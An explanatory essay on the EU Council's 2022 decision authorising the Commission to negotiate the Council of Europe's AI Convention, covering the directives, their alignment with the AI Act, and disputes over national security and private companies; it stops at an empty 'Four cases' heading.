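# The EU Council's mandate to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI

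## Background: the two Councils, the planned treaty and the 2022 decision

On 21 November 2022 the Council of the European Union authorised the European Commission to negotiate an international treaty on artificial intelligence on the EU's behalf. The treaty was a project of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, and became the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, or the Convention for short. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026. The authorisation, or mandate, consists of a short legal act, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), and a set of negotiating directives, which are numbered aims and procedures that the Commission had to follow in the talks.

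When ministers gave the mandate, the EU was still writing the AI Act, its general law on AI. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and it became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 only in June 2024. So for about a year and a half the EU was negotiating two sets of rules on much the same subject, the Act among its own institutions and the treaty with outside states. Much of the mandate is meant to keep the treaty from interfering with the Act.

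### Two organisations with similar names

The Council of the European Union ("the Council") is an EU institution made up of ministers from the 27 member states. Different ministers attend depending on the subject. The Council passes most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament. Member states take turns holding its Presidency, or chair, for six months each, and Czechia held it in the second half of 2022. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and usually represents the EU in treaty talks.

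The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg and is not part of the EU. It has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries and others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine. It works largely through treaties that states choose to join, the best known of which is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Its decision-making body, which is easy to confuse with the EU's Council, is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the 46 foreign ministers or their deputies. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe and can join one of its treaties only if the treaty allows it.

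This double membership shaped the mandate. The 27 EU governments already had their own seats at the Council of Europe when the Commission asked to negotiate there on their behalf.

### How the treaty project began

On 11 September 2019, the Committee of Ministers decided to set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) summarises its work. CAHAI produced a feasibility study in December 2020, consulted outside groups in the spring of 2021, and finished on 3 December 2021 with a list of possible elements for a treaty. It proposed sorting AI systems into low, high and unacceptable risk and banning those with unacceptable risk. It also highlighted mass surveillance and social scoring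 that decides who gets essential services. Under its proposals, people would have a right to know that they were dealing with a machine and a right to a remedy before a national authority. CAHAI wanted to leave deepfakes to other laws and saw impact assessment as a non-binding supplement.

A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over for 2022 to 2024 and first met from 4 to 6 April 2022. On 30 June 2022 the Committee of Ministers told it to proceed quickly with a legally binding instrument that would cover AI across all sectors and concentrate on general principles. States outside the Council of Europe, such as the United States, Canada and Japan, were to be able to take part, so the text could not be written for Europe alone.

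The first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), bears the same date. It was a proposal by the CAI's chair, which no government had yet agreed to, and it went further than the phrase "general principles" suggests. Its 28 articles applied to the design, development and use of AI systems by public bodies and private companies, except for systems used for national defence. People whose rights were at stake would learn that an AI system had taken or substantially informed a decision, and could ask for a human to review it. States would have to adopt a method for assessing risk, which CAHAI had proposed as an optional supplement, based on a model in an appendix that was still unwritten. Systems posing "significant" risk would be subject to obligations to reduce it. States would also need legal powers to impose a moratorium or ban in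 cases of "unacceptable" risk.

The chair also proposed some outright bans. One covered public authorities' use of AI with biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their emotions. Another covered social scoring for access to essential services where it led to unjustified or unrelated disadvantage. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act had a similar structure, with tiers of risk and a short list of bans, but the scope of the bans differed. The Commission had proposed to ban real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions, which was much narrower than the chair's wording on biometrics.

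The closing articles let the EU sign the treaty alongside states. They also contained a disconnection clause, under which EU members would apply EU law among themselves where it covered the subject. The articles barred reservations, which allow a state to join a treaty while opting out of particular provisions.

### How the EU makes a treaty

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties, sets out the procedure. For an agreement like this one it runs as follows:

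1. The Commission recommends to the Council that the EU open negotiations.
2. The Council authorises the talks and names the negotiator. It may attach directives, and it may appoint a special committee of member states' officials whom the negotiator must consult.
3. The negotiator works out a text with the other parties, in consultation with that committee.
4. On the negotiator's proposal, the Council authorises signature. Signature approves the text but does not yet bind the EU to it.
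5. The European Parliament gives or refuses its consent. It has this vote on agreements in fields where it legislates jointly with the Council, as it did on the AI Act, but it cannot amend the text.
6. The Council adopts a decision on conclusion, the EU's internal commitment to be bound, and the EU then deposits its ratification.

Only the first two steps took place in 2022. Concluding a treaty requires a separate proposal. For the Convention, this came on 3 June 2025, the date on the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Parliament does not vote on opening negotiations, but the Council has to keep it informed.

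How far the EU can go at each step depends on its competence, or legal power to act in a field. In a field of exclusive competence, only the EU may make binding commitments. Customs duties are one such field, so the EU can promise Japan a lower tariff on cars but France cannot. In a field of shared competence, both the EU and its member states may act, but the states may do so only to the extent that the EU has not. Environmental policy is a shared competence, and both the EU and its member states are parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change.

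AI is not on the TFEU's list of fields where the EU has exclusive competence, so the Commission relied on Article 3(2), which makes that competence exclusive for any treaty that could affect the EU's common rules or change their scope. The Commission argued that an agreement meets this test if EU law already covers its subject to a large extent, and that the EU already had plenty of law that touched AI, on product safety, services, data protection and discrimination. It also cited Court of Justice rulings that future EU law counts so far as it is foreseeable, which brought in the draft AI Act. This last point probably mattered most, since in 2022 the EU had no general law on AI in force. The Council adopted the Commission's reasoning almost word for word in the preamble to its decision, but gave a narrower authorisation than the Commission had requested.

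### From August to November 2022

The Commission adopted its recommendation, COM(2022) 414, on 18 August 2022. It went to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, a group of member state officials that prepares the Council's decisions on digital matters. The officials first discussed it on 8 September and had a week to send written comments.

The Czech Presidency then rewrote the text with the Council's lawyers. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), dated 7 October, offered two versions, Options A and B, which differed mainly on national security. Both limited the Commission to matters of exclusive EU competence, added a reference to Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market, and named the telecommunications working party as the body the Commission would report to.

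The officials discussed the two options on 13 October. (A Council note from November dates this discussion to September, evidently by mistake, because the options did not exist then.) On the same day the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, issued an opinion in favour of opening negotiations. A second compromise text followed on 25 October. Two days later the working party finished examining the draft and agreed to send it to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, according to *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Council of the EU's covering note to them.

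Nobody debated the text after that. The ambassadors' committee, Coreper, approved it on 18 November as an "I" item, which needs no discussion. The record of that meeting (Council of the EU, 2022) includes a statement in which the Commission welcomed the "swift progress" but objected to several of the changes on legal grounds. Three days later the mandate went to ministers as an "A" item, the equivalent at their level.

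Agriculture and fisheries ministers adopted the mandate on 21 November 2022. They could do so because the Council is legally a single body, and any line-up of ministers can adopt a text that the ambassadors have settled. The Council of the EU's *List of 'A' Items* (2022) lists the mandate fifth of nine non-legislative points, and its *Agriculture and Fisheries Council, 21 November 2022* (2022) confirms that the "A" items passed without discussion. The Council's *Draft Minutes* (2022) record that the ministers discussed forests, the energy use of fishing fleets, algae and the price of fertiliser. Zdeněk Nekula, the Czech agriculture minister, signed the decision as president of the meeting.

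The meeting was probably chosen because of timing, though none of these records gives a reason. The telecommunications ministers' next regular session was not due until 5 and 6 December, after the CAI's plenary sessions on the zero draft, which its August timetable had set for September and late November. Officials had disagreed over the mandate and needed two rounds of compromise texts to settle their differences, so the ministers' silence is poor evidence that it was uncontroversial.

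Those officials were handling the AI Act in the same weeks. The Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2022) for 25 October lists the Presidency's fourth compromise text of the AI Act on the telecommunications working party's agenda. The treaty mandate was on the working party's agenda two days later, and the notices for both meetings list some of the same contacts in the Council's secretariat. On 18 November, the ambassadors approved the mandate and prepared the Council's general approach on the AI Act, its agreed position for talks with Parliament, which the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022) lists among the points for discussion. The Council adopted that position on 6 December, according to a legal note on JD Supra, fifteen days after it adopted the mandate. The officials who wrote the instructions for Strasbourg therefore had a fairly exact idea of what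 the member states wanted from the AI Act, but not of how Parliament would respond.

### What the decision contains

The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, published the decision on 2 December 2022 (L 311, p. 138). The decision has twelve recitals, which give the reasons for it, and three articles.

Article 1 authorises the Commission to open negotiations on behalf of the EU "as regards matters falling within the exclusive competence of the Union". The August recommendation would have authorised the Commission to negotiate the treaty without this limit. The article does not specify where exclusive competence ends. The Commission considered the limit legally wrong and had its objection entered in the minutes.

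Under the second paragraph of Article 1, the Commission "shall" conduct the negotiations on the basis of the directives in an addendum to the decision, so they are binding. But in the Presidency's October draft, each group of directives lists results that the Union "should aim to achieve", among them a treaty compatible with the AI Act. The Commission can therefore follow such directives without achieving the results, which seems unavoidable in a forum where dozens of other states have a say. The same paragraph of Article 1 allows for revising and developing the directives as the talks evolve, a sensible precaution when both the treaty and the AI Act were still changing.

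Article 2 covers supervision of the negotiations. The Commission's recommendation had left the name of the special committee blank, and the Council chose the telecommunications working party. The Commission must regularly consult the working party and report to it on the steps it takes. If the Council asks, the Commission must also report to the Council on the conduct and outcome of the talks, in writing if necessary. The Commission does not need the working party's approval under the article. In practice, the people negotiating the AI Act for their governments would also monitor the treaty negotiations.

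The last paragraph of Article 2 requires the EU and the member states to cooperate closely where the subject falls partly within the competence of each, so that the EU presents a united front. This fits awkwardly with Article 1, which covers only exclusive EU competence, so the Council of the EU was evidently allowing for the possibility that the treaty would go beyond that competence. The Council also noted in the recitals that the decision leaves member states free to take part in the negotiations and to sign or ratify the treaty themselves.

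Article 3 addresses the decision to the Commission. Under EU law, a decision with a named addressee binds only that addressee, so the decision itself places no duty on the 27 governments that had their own seats in Strasbourg. To guide their conduct, the Council relied on sincere cooperation, the general duty in the EU treaties for the EU and its members to assist each other. It wrote in recital 11 that member states at the talks should support the EU's negotiator "in full mutual respect".

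## Keeping the treaty consistent with the AI Act

A treaty that the EU concludes binds its institutions and its member states, and it ranks above ordinary EU legislation. The Court of Justice reads EU laws in line with such treaties where it can, and it may strike down a law that conflicts with a treaty rule precise enough for a court to apply. The 2022 talks in Strasbourg could therefore have constrained the AI Act before it became law. For example, if the EU had joined a treaty containing the zero draft's ban on public authorities' use of biometrics, its lawmakers might have been unable to allow the police exceptions they were still debating. The Council of the EU gave this kind of risk as a reason for negotiating, saying it wanted to "protect the integrity of Union law".

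### What the directives asked for

The quotations from the directives here come from the Presidency's October compromise draft. The adopted text, document 14173/22 ADD 1, may differ, since officials worked on the package for almost three more weeks.

Directives 5 and 11 in the Council of the EU draft ask for a treaty compatible with single market law, other EU law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Directives 6 and 12 deal with the proposed AI Act, "taking into account future developments in the legislative process". That phrase required the Commission to follow a text that was still changing. Ministers agreed their version of the Act in December 2022, Parliament voted for a rather different one in June 2023, and the two sides reached a compromise only in December 2023. For most of that time, nobody in Strasbourg could know, for instance, what the Act would let the police do with facial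 recognition. The safest treaty was one general enough to fit any version of the Act the EU might adopt. Revising the directives to keep up with the Act could have led to a dispute, because the Commission maintained, in the statement recorded by the Council of the EU, that revisions were subject to its right of initiative.

Several other directives called for features that the draft Act already had. Directive 14 called for a risk-based approach, with rules scaled to the level of risk and no disproportionate burdens on companies. Directive 18 was meant to leave room for regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where developers can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Under directive 13, parties should be free to protect people more than the treaty requires, and the treaty should not weaken the guarantees in EU law. If the treaty turned out weaker than the AI Act, the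 EU could therefore keep its stricter rules and comply with both. A conflict could arise only if the treaty was stricter than the Act or structured differently.

The Commission got most of this. Under the final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), states must grade their measures by the severity and probability of harm, and Article 22 lets them give wider protection. Article 13 barely obliges states to enable sandboxes, since it calls on each party to do so only "as appropriate".

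The Presidency also changed the wording of directive 12. The European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) had specified treaty provisions "fully compatible with the provisions" of the Act. The October draft changed this to "fully consistent with the objectives and the provisions". On an ordinary reading, two texts are compatible if a party can obey both at once. Consistency with objectives is stricter, because the treaty must also serve the same ends. Suppose the treaty had required a separate national licence for any AI system used in hiring. A company could obey both texts by getting the licence and passing the Act's checks, but the licences would defeat the Act's aim of letting an approved system circulate throughout the EU. The reference to objectives also suited a law that was still changing, since the Act's aims were much more stable than its articles.

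The negotiators probably attached little importance to this difference. The Presidency described its edits only as clarifying how the treaty and the Act relate, and it left "compatible" in directives 6 and 11. The two options it offered for directive 12 differed by a few further words about scope, which concerned national security.

### Waiting for the mandate

The Commission apparently dealt with the timing problem by delaying the talks. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the CAI's work until the member states gave them a mandate and guidelines in November 2022. The AI Act was at a critical stage at the time. Negotiations began in earnest only in spring 2023.

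Hoxtell bases the account of deliberate slowing on two interviews, but the published drafts fit the timeline. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) found in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the revised zero draft of February 2023 was largely similar to the original and that substantive changes first appeared in July 2023. The drafts cannot show who caused the standstill, because the CAI kept governments' positions confidential. Whatever its cause, the delay helped the EU. The CAI finished its text in March 2024, three months after the compromise on the Act, so the Commission knew during the last rounds what the treaty had to be consistent with.

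EU officials assumed throughout that complying with the AI Act would be enough to comply with the treaty, and according to Hoxtell this guided their entire approach. It also made them willing to accept vaguer wording in exchange for wider membership, since a vague treaty could not lower protection inside the EU.

### The disconnection clause

Directive 22 asked for a disconnection clause, which the chair had already included in the zero draft. Under such a clause, EU members apply EU law among themselves and the treaty in their relations with other parties.

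Suppose Germany, France and the United Kingdom have all joined the Convention, and a German company sells software for ranking job applicants to employers in Paris and London. The AI Act applies between Germany and France, so once the software has passed the Act's checks in Germany, it can go on sale in France, and the French government cannot cite the Convention to demand a further test. The Convention applies in full between Germany and the United Kingdom, so the British government could complain to the Conference of the Parties, which oversees the treaty, that Germany was neglecting the risks of such software. Germany could respond that it meets its obligations under the Convention by applying the AI Act, but it could not argue that the Act exempts it from those obligations.

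Article 27(2) of the Convention follows this pattern, but in one respect it is stronger than what the Council requested. Directive 22 would have allowed EU members to keep applying EU law among themselves, whereas the article requires them to. The article also extends the arrangement to other parties to the extent that EU rules bind them, which could matter for Norway and Iceland because they adopt much single market law by agreement with the EU.

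However, the article applies only where EU rules on the matter exist. It also preserves the Convention's object and purpose, which Article 1 defines as keeping AI activities fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. EU members could not pass a law that undermined the Convention and then rely on the article to justify it. The article also doesn't reduce their obligations to parties outside the EU.

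The clause also fits awkwardly in a human rights treaty. A rule about relations between states makes sense for goods or data that cross a border, but most human rights duties are owed by a government to the people under its authority. If a French agency uses AI to refuse a benefit to someone in Lyon, that person's right to a remedy has little to do with relations between France and Germany. The clause also has no effect unless at least two EU member states are parties, and under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), only the EU itself was to join. It is therefore mostly a safeguard in case member states join later. The final text's general wording probably did more to protect the AI Act.

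### How the two texts compare

The Convention and the Act define an AI system in nearly the same words, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Both definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which updated its own in November 2023, as the European Commission notes. Non-EU negotiators probably found an OECD definition easier to accept than one written by the EU.

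In other respects the two are different kinds of law. The AI Act sorts systems into levels of risk and places duties directly on the companies and public bodies that provide or use them. The Convention has no levels of risk, and its duties fall on states, which choose the laws or other measures to carry them out. The zero draft was closer to the Act. As Stoyanova shows, it defined an "AI provider", an "AI user" and an "AI subject" (a person affected by a system), and it gave AI subjects concrete rights, such as access to records. The CAI removed all three terms in the July 2023 draft. It had dropped the levels of risk very early on, but the talks were confidential, so its reasons cannot be documented. Dropping the levels suited the EU, because a competing list of banned or risky systems would have been the most likely source of conflict with the Act.

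Stoyanova thinks it is too simple to conclude from this that the Convention protects people less, because a system can escape the Act's high-risk category. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system in one of the listed high-risk areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that sorts asylum files for a caseworker might qualify. The Convention contains no such exemption, so a government's duties would cover the software as long as it could interfere with human rights. But Stoyanova also finds that the drafters gradually lowered the concrete level of protection, and that the Convention does little to specify what human rights law demands of AI. Its requirements for governments are therefore much less exact than the Act's high-risk rules.

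### Should the treaty have added more?

In *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, accepted that the treaty should be consistent with the AI Act but thought this was too modest an aim. He objected that the Commission's negotiating directives put single market law ahead of fundamental rights, even though the Council of Europe's remit was much broader than the market. He saw the treaty as a chance to complement the Act, particularly by filling what he and his fellow data protection authorities had called a "blind spot" in the Commission's proposal for the Act, which did not mention the people whom AI systems affect.

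He recommended directives on minimum procedural rights for those people and a method for assessing a system's effects on human rights. He also wanted the treaty to ban certain systems outright, which the Commission's directives did not mention. His list went well beyond the proposed Act and included any automated recognition of faces, gait or voices in public spaces, crime prediction based on profiling, and most uses of AI to infer emotions.

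The Presidency's draft predates the opinion by six days and already contained a new sentence in directive 7 that made respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law the treaty's aim. The adopted decision added a recital acknowledging that the treaty might set high international standards. This may have been a gesture towards the EDPS, but recitals do not set negotiating objectives.

Parliament's rapporteurs later replied, in effect, to the supervisor in the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). They describe the Convention as an international baseline and argue that the AI Act and other EU law already give a higher and more detailed level of protection, as Article 22 permits. They are mostly right, but they concede his point, because he wanted the treaty to raise protection inside the EU and a baseline below the existing level cannot do that.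 The final AI Act includes part of what he wanted, a right to complain and a right to an explanation of some decisions. His wider bans appear in neither text. The Convention requires each party only to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Implementation through EU law alone

Article 3 of the European Commission's 2025 proposal provides that the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The EU would need no separate implementing law, and member states could not use the Convention as grounds for their own AI rules. The Commission argued that the Act already largely covered the Convention's principles and obligations. It had a stake in this argument because it based its claim to exclusive competence on the same overlap.

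Such a rule has effect only within the EU. Under international law, a party cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach of a treaty. If the AI Act and the other EU laws do not meet the Convention's requirements, the EU is responsible for the shortfall, and it has ruled out using other means to correct it.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, soon tested this arrangement. The Council and Parliament announced a provisional agreement on it on 7 May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU bodies reach provisional agreement on AI Act* (2026). The agreement postponed the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and asylum from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products subject to safety rules to 2 August 2028. The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May, eight days after its lawmakers announced that they had agreed to postpone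 many of the rules meant to implement it. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The postponed rules are important for the Convention. The European Parliament put the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and technical documentation, first among the means of implementing it. It also called the fundamental rights impact assessment, one of the delayed duties, a "particularly important bridge" between the two texts. Public authorities must carry out this assessment before certain high-risk uses.

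Other EU law fills part of the gap. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and EU law on discrimination and product safety remains in force. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment when the processing of personal data poses a high risk. This requirement fills a fair amount of the gap when an agency uses personal data to decide who gets a benefit, but much less when a system processes no personal data. Such systems can still affect people's rights, as the EDPS pointed out in 2022.

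The delay probably does not breach the Convention, which leaves the choice of measures largely to its parties. The Convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Each party must report on its measures within two years of becoming a party. The EU could not have become a party before September 2026, so its report cannot be due before September 2028, a month after the last of the postponed duties begins to apply.

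## Whether the treaty covers national security and private companies

The mandate also had to deal with the treaty's scope. The zero draft covered both AI used to protect national security and AI built or used by private companies, and governments argued over both into the last months of the talks. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies and came to insist that it leave out national security, while the United States wanted the reverse.

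### Options A and B

National defence concerns armed forces and their weapons, while national security also includes intelligence work, such as catching spies and tracking terrorist groups. The Council of Europe's zero draft exempted only defence, so it covered intelligence services' surveillance software. A government could restrict some rights on national security grounds if this was necessary and proportionate, for example by not telling a suspect that AI had informed a decision. That exception did not apply to the chair's proposed ban on public authorities using biometrics to identify people. Read literally, the ban would have stopped intelligence services from using facial recognition.

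EU governments regard national security as their own business, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties, makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. The two options that the Czech Presidency circulated on 7 October 2022 were different ways of protecting that responsibility.

| | Option A | Option B | Adopted decision |
|---|---|---|---|
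| Recital on national security | Sole responsibility of each member state | No such sentence | Sole responsibility of each member state (recital 10) |
| Directive 12 | Treaty consistent with the AI Act's objectives and provisions | The same, "including as regards the scope" | Not printed with the decision |
| Who does what in the talks | Commission and member states cooperate closely where each has part of the competence | Member states support the Commission | Option A's wording (last paragraph of Article 2) |

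Option B would have done more to keep intelligence services out of the treaty, even though it lacked the sentence about national security. The Presidency explained in the Council of the EU draft that a treaty with the same scope as the AI Act could not address national security, because the Act did not. Under Option A, the treaty might still cover national security, but part of the treaty would then fall within the member states' competence, and they could negotiate that part themselves. Governments were in effect choosing between negotiating on national security themselves and trying to exclude it from the treaty.

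The Presidency described the AI Act this way before Parliament had agreed to the exemption for national security. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military purposes, as Hoxtell points out. The member states added the national security exemption, and by November 2022 they had written it into the Council's position on the Act. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes the exemption to the wishes of "a number of Member States".

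The published parts of the Council of the EU's decision follow Option A. Recital 10 keeps Option A's sentence on national security, with "should remain" changed to "remains", and the last paragraph of Article 2 repeats the option's wording on shared competence exactly. The rest of recital 10 appeared in both options, so it does not show which one the officials preferred. That text lets member states define their essential security interests "while not rendering Union law inapplicable". This follows a 2020 Court of Justice ruling that a government cannot avoid applying EU law merely by citing national security.

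It is not known whether the final directive 12 contains Option B's phrase "including as regards the scope". Officials could have combined the two options, since a government can consider national security its own responsibility and also want it kept out of a treaty. The second compromise text, of 25 October, would have been the natural place to do that.

### How national security came to be left out

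According to a Commission representative whom Hoxtell interviewed, the Council never gave the Commission a mandate to include national security in the treaty. This is consistent with either version of directive 12. Option A's limit to exclusive EU competence would have kept the Commission from addressing national security, while Option B would have required the Commission to argue for leaving it out.

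The Commission was at first unsure of its position because the AI Act's exemption was still under debate. Once the exemption was settled, the Commission insisted that the treaty follow the Act. Its conduct fits Option B's wording somewhat better, but it could have taken the same position under Option A, which already required consistency with the Act's provisions.

The Biden administration argued that the treaty should cover national security. Hoxtell gives two reasons, based on interviews with a government participant and a civil society representative. First, the treaty would be open to countries around the world, and if it covered national security, a government that disregards human rights, such as China's, could join only by accepting limits on its security services. Second, US officials thought democracies should not exempt themselves on security grounds from a treaty meant to set a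 global standard.

The argument about China is the weaker of the two. A government can join a treaty and then ignore it, and the final Convention restricts membership more directly. A state that took no part in the talks can join only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it. The argument about setting a standard is harder to answer. Once democracies exempt their own intelligence services, they have weaker grounds to object when other governments call the surveillance of journalists a security matter.

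Before the talks began, civil society groups had similarly said in AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Civil Society Statement ahead of Inaugural Meeting* (2022) that they would oppose any treaty that did not cover national security and potential dual-use systems, which have both civilian and security uses. They later warned that an exemption could become a blanket cover for abuses. The United States eventually accepted that the EU and other states would not change their position.

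### What Article 3(2) does

Under Article 3(2) of the Convention, a party "shall not be required to apply" it to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, though a government may choose to apply it to its intelligence services. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. That exclusion was hardly negotiable because, as the European Commission notes, the Council of Europe's founding Statute keeps defence out of the organisation's remit.

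The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the Convention for the EU, states that national security activities "are excluded from the scope", which is stronger than permission to leave them out. The difference is small for the EU, because the AI Act also excludes these activities and the decision tells the Commission not to discuss them with the other parties.

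Article 3(2) also records an understanding that exempt activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Hoxtell calls this wording a victory for civil society, based on an interview with a civil society representative. The victory is modest, because the human rights treaties that a state has joined bind its intelligence services regardless of Article 3(2). For example, someone whom a French service has watched unlawfully can take France to the European Court of Human Rights. They could not bring such a case against the United States, which is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

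The exemption removes the Convention's own requirements, such as risk assessment, records that an affected person can use to contest a decision, and reports to the other parties. These requirements were the Convention's main practical additions to existing law. They would probably have mattered most in intelligence work, where people rarely learn that an AI system has singled them out.

The AI Act's exemption is narrower than the Convention's in one respect. It covers systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whereas the Convention exempts any activity "related to" protecting national security. If a company sells the same facial recognition software to a police force and an intelligence service, it must meet the Act's requirements for that software because the software also has a policing use. The Convention doesn't require the government to apply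 its rules to the intelligence service's searches.

During the talks, Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, a summary of reporting by the news site Euractiv, described the treaty's exemptions for national security, defence and law enforcement as much broader than the AI Act's. It blamed the Commission's effort to align the two texts. The final Convention has no separate exemption for law enforcement. According to its explanatory report, the drafters' guide to the text, the Convention covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake. It also covers dual-use systems intended for purposes other than national security. Civil society therefore got part of what it asked for on dual use, though governments will usually be the first to judge what counts as a national security interest.

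### The dispute over private companies

Article 4 of the zero draft named "public or private actors". Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which published the leaked draft, mistakenly describes it as covering only the public sector, perhaps because one article set extra duties for public bodies. In the October compromise draft of the mandate, directive 14 called for rules "applicable to public and private entities", and the Council assumed in recital 5 of its decision that the treaty would cover both.

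Several delegations said in September 2022 that the treaty should cover the private sector. According to Statewatch, the United Kingdom's comments did not say this, but British officials had written them during a change of government and called them initial views.

From the start, the United States opposed covering private companies. Its negotiators could accept binding rules for government use of AI and for contractors working for government agencies, because US law already gave the executive branch authority over both. Congress was still debating whether to regulate other companies, and Hoxtell reports that the negotiators did not want to preempt its decision.

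The US delegation proposed an opt-in clause at a CAI plenary around the start of June 2023. Bertuzzi's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023), a Euractiv article, quotes the clause. Under the clause, the treaty would apply to AI systems that a government used itself or that others used "on behalf of" it. Each party could declare, when it signed or later, how much further the treaty should apply. A party that made no declaration would have no obligations regarding private companies.

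The Commission instead wanted an opt-out model, under which the treaty would apply to private companies unless a party declared that it would not. A government could reach the same legal result under either model, but with an opt-out, the US government would have had to announce publicly that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. With an opt-in, it could exempt them without saying anything, which Bertuzzi saw as the purpose of the American design.

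The Commission argued that companies can endanger human rights as much as governments can, and that a treaty limited to the public sector would be too narrow. It also had a practical interest in covering companies, since the AI Act was about to bind those in Europe. Companies put up little resistance. Hoxtell found that those based in the EU would have to comply with the Act anyway, and that American ones did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them.

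The United Kingdom, Canada and Israel supported the American position in 2023, according to Bertuzzi. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* lists Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as supporters in the final round. The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote because they are only observers at the Council of Europe. But they could decline to sign, and many participants thought the treaty would mean much less without them.

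That gave the Americans a strong negotiating position against the EU. Many member states, including Germany, France and Spain, shared the Commission's preference for wide membership over strict wording. Bertuzzi's anonymous source added that the Council of Europe's secretariat hoped for American money to promote the treaty, but nobody has confirmed this. Stoyanova shows that the July 2023 draft no longer covered private companies directly. By January 2024 the talks were deadlocked, and the CAI reached a compromise only in the final round in March.

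### The compromise in Article 3(1)

Under Article 3(1)(a) of the Convention, each party must apply the Convention to AI activities by public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf". Under Article 3(1)(b), each party must also "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of all other private actors, in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose.

A party can meet the duty in point (b) by applying the Convention's principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen when it signs or ratifies, and it may change its declaration later. The Commission secured this compulsory declaration, according to Hoxtell.

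Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed, and even describes the treaty as excluding private-sector uses of AI. Stoyanova reads the same article as binding every party to regulate private actors, though the duty reaches companies only through national measures. She compares this duty to those under the European Convention on Human Rights, which may require a government to protect people from harm by private parties.

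Stoyanova is right about the legal text. Under the American proposal of 2023, a government that made no declaration would have had no duties concerning private companies. The final article requires a declaration, and a government that fails to make one still has to address the risks from private companies' use of AI.

But Hoxtell's reading is probably closer to what will happen in practice. No party has to give a bank's customers the remedies that the Convention requires for people dealing with a public authority. Under the explanatory report, which Stoyanova quotes, a party can fulfil the duty through "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore endorse an industry code of conduct, declare it an appropriate measure and reasonably claim to have complied. Stoyanova herself finds the two choices hard to tell apart, which would make it difficult to prove that a party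 had done too little.

Hoxtell also credits the EU's resistance with bringing government contractors under the treaty. This seems doubtful, since the American proposal already covered anyone acting on a government's behalf. The EU's gains were the general duty in point (b) and the requirement that each government declare how it will meet that duty.

Civil society groups argued that most risks to human rights come from how companies design and use AI, and that leaving companies out would make the treaty largely symbolic. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, also criticised the treaty's scope in its April 2024 opinion on the draft.

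The EU chose the stricter option. In a declaration attached to the 2026 decision, the Council of the European Union commits the EU to apply the treaty's Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. The EU will do this by implementing the AI Act, and other EU law may also apply.

This wording leaves some doubt about how much the EU has promised. The Act has few requirements for systems outside its high-risk category, but the Convention's principles apply to those systems too. If a shop uses a low-risk system in a way that harms someone's privacy, that person will have to rely on data protection law, which the declaration mentions only in general terms. The declaration also covers only activities in the EU, so it excludes systems that European companies sell only abroad.

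### Four cases

The cases below show how these rules affect particular AI systems. They are set in an EU country and assume that the Convention is in force and that the AI Act's postponed duties apply.

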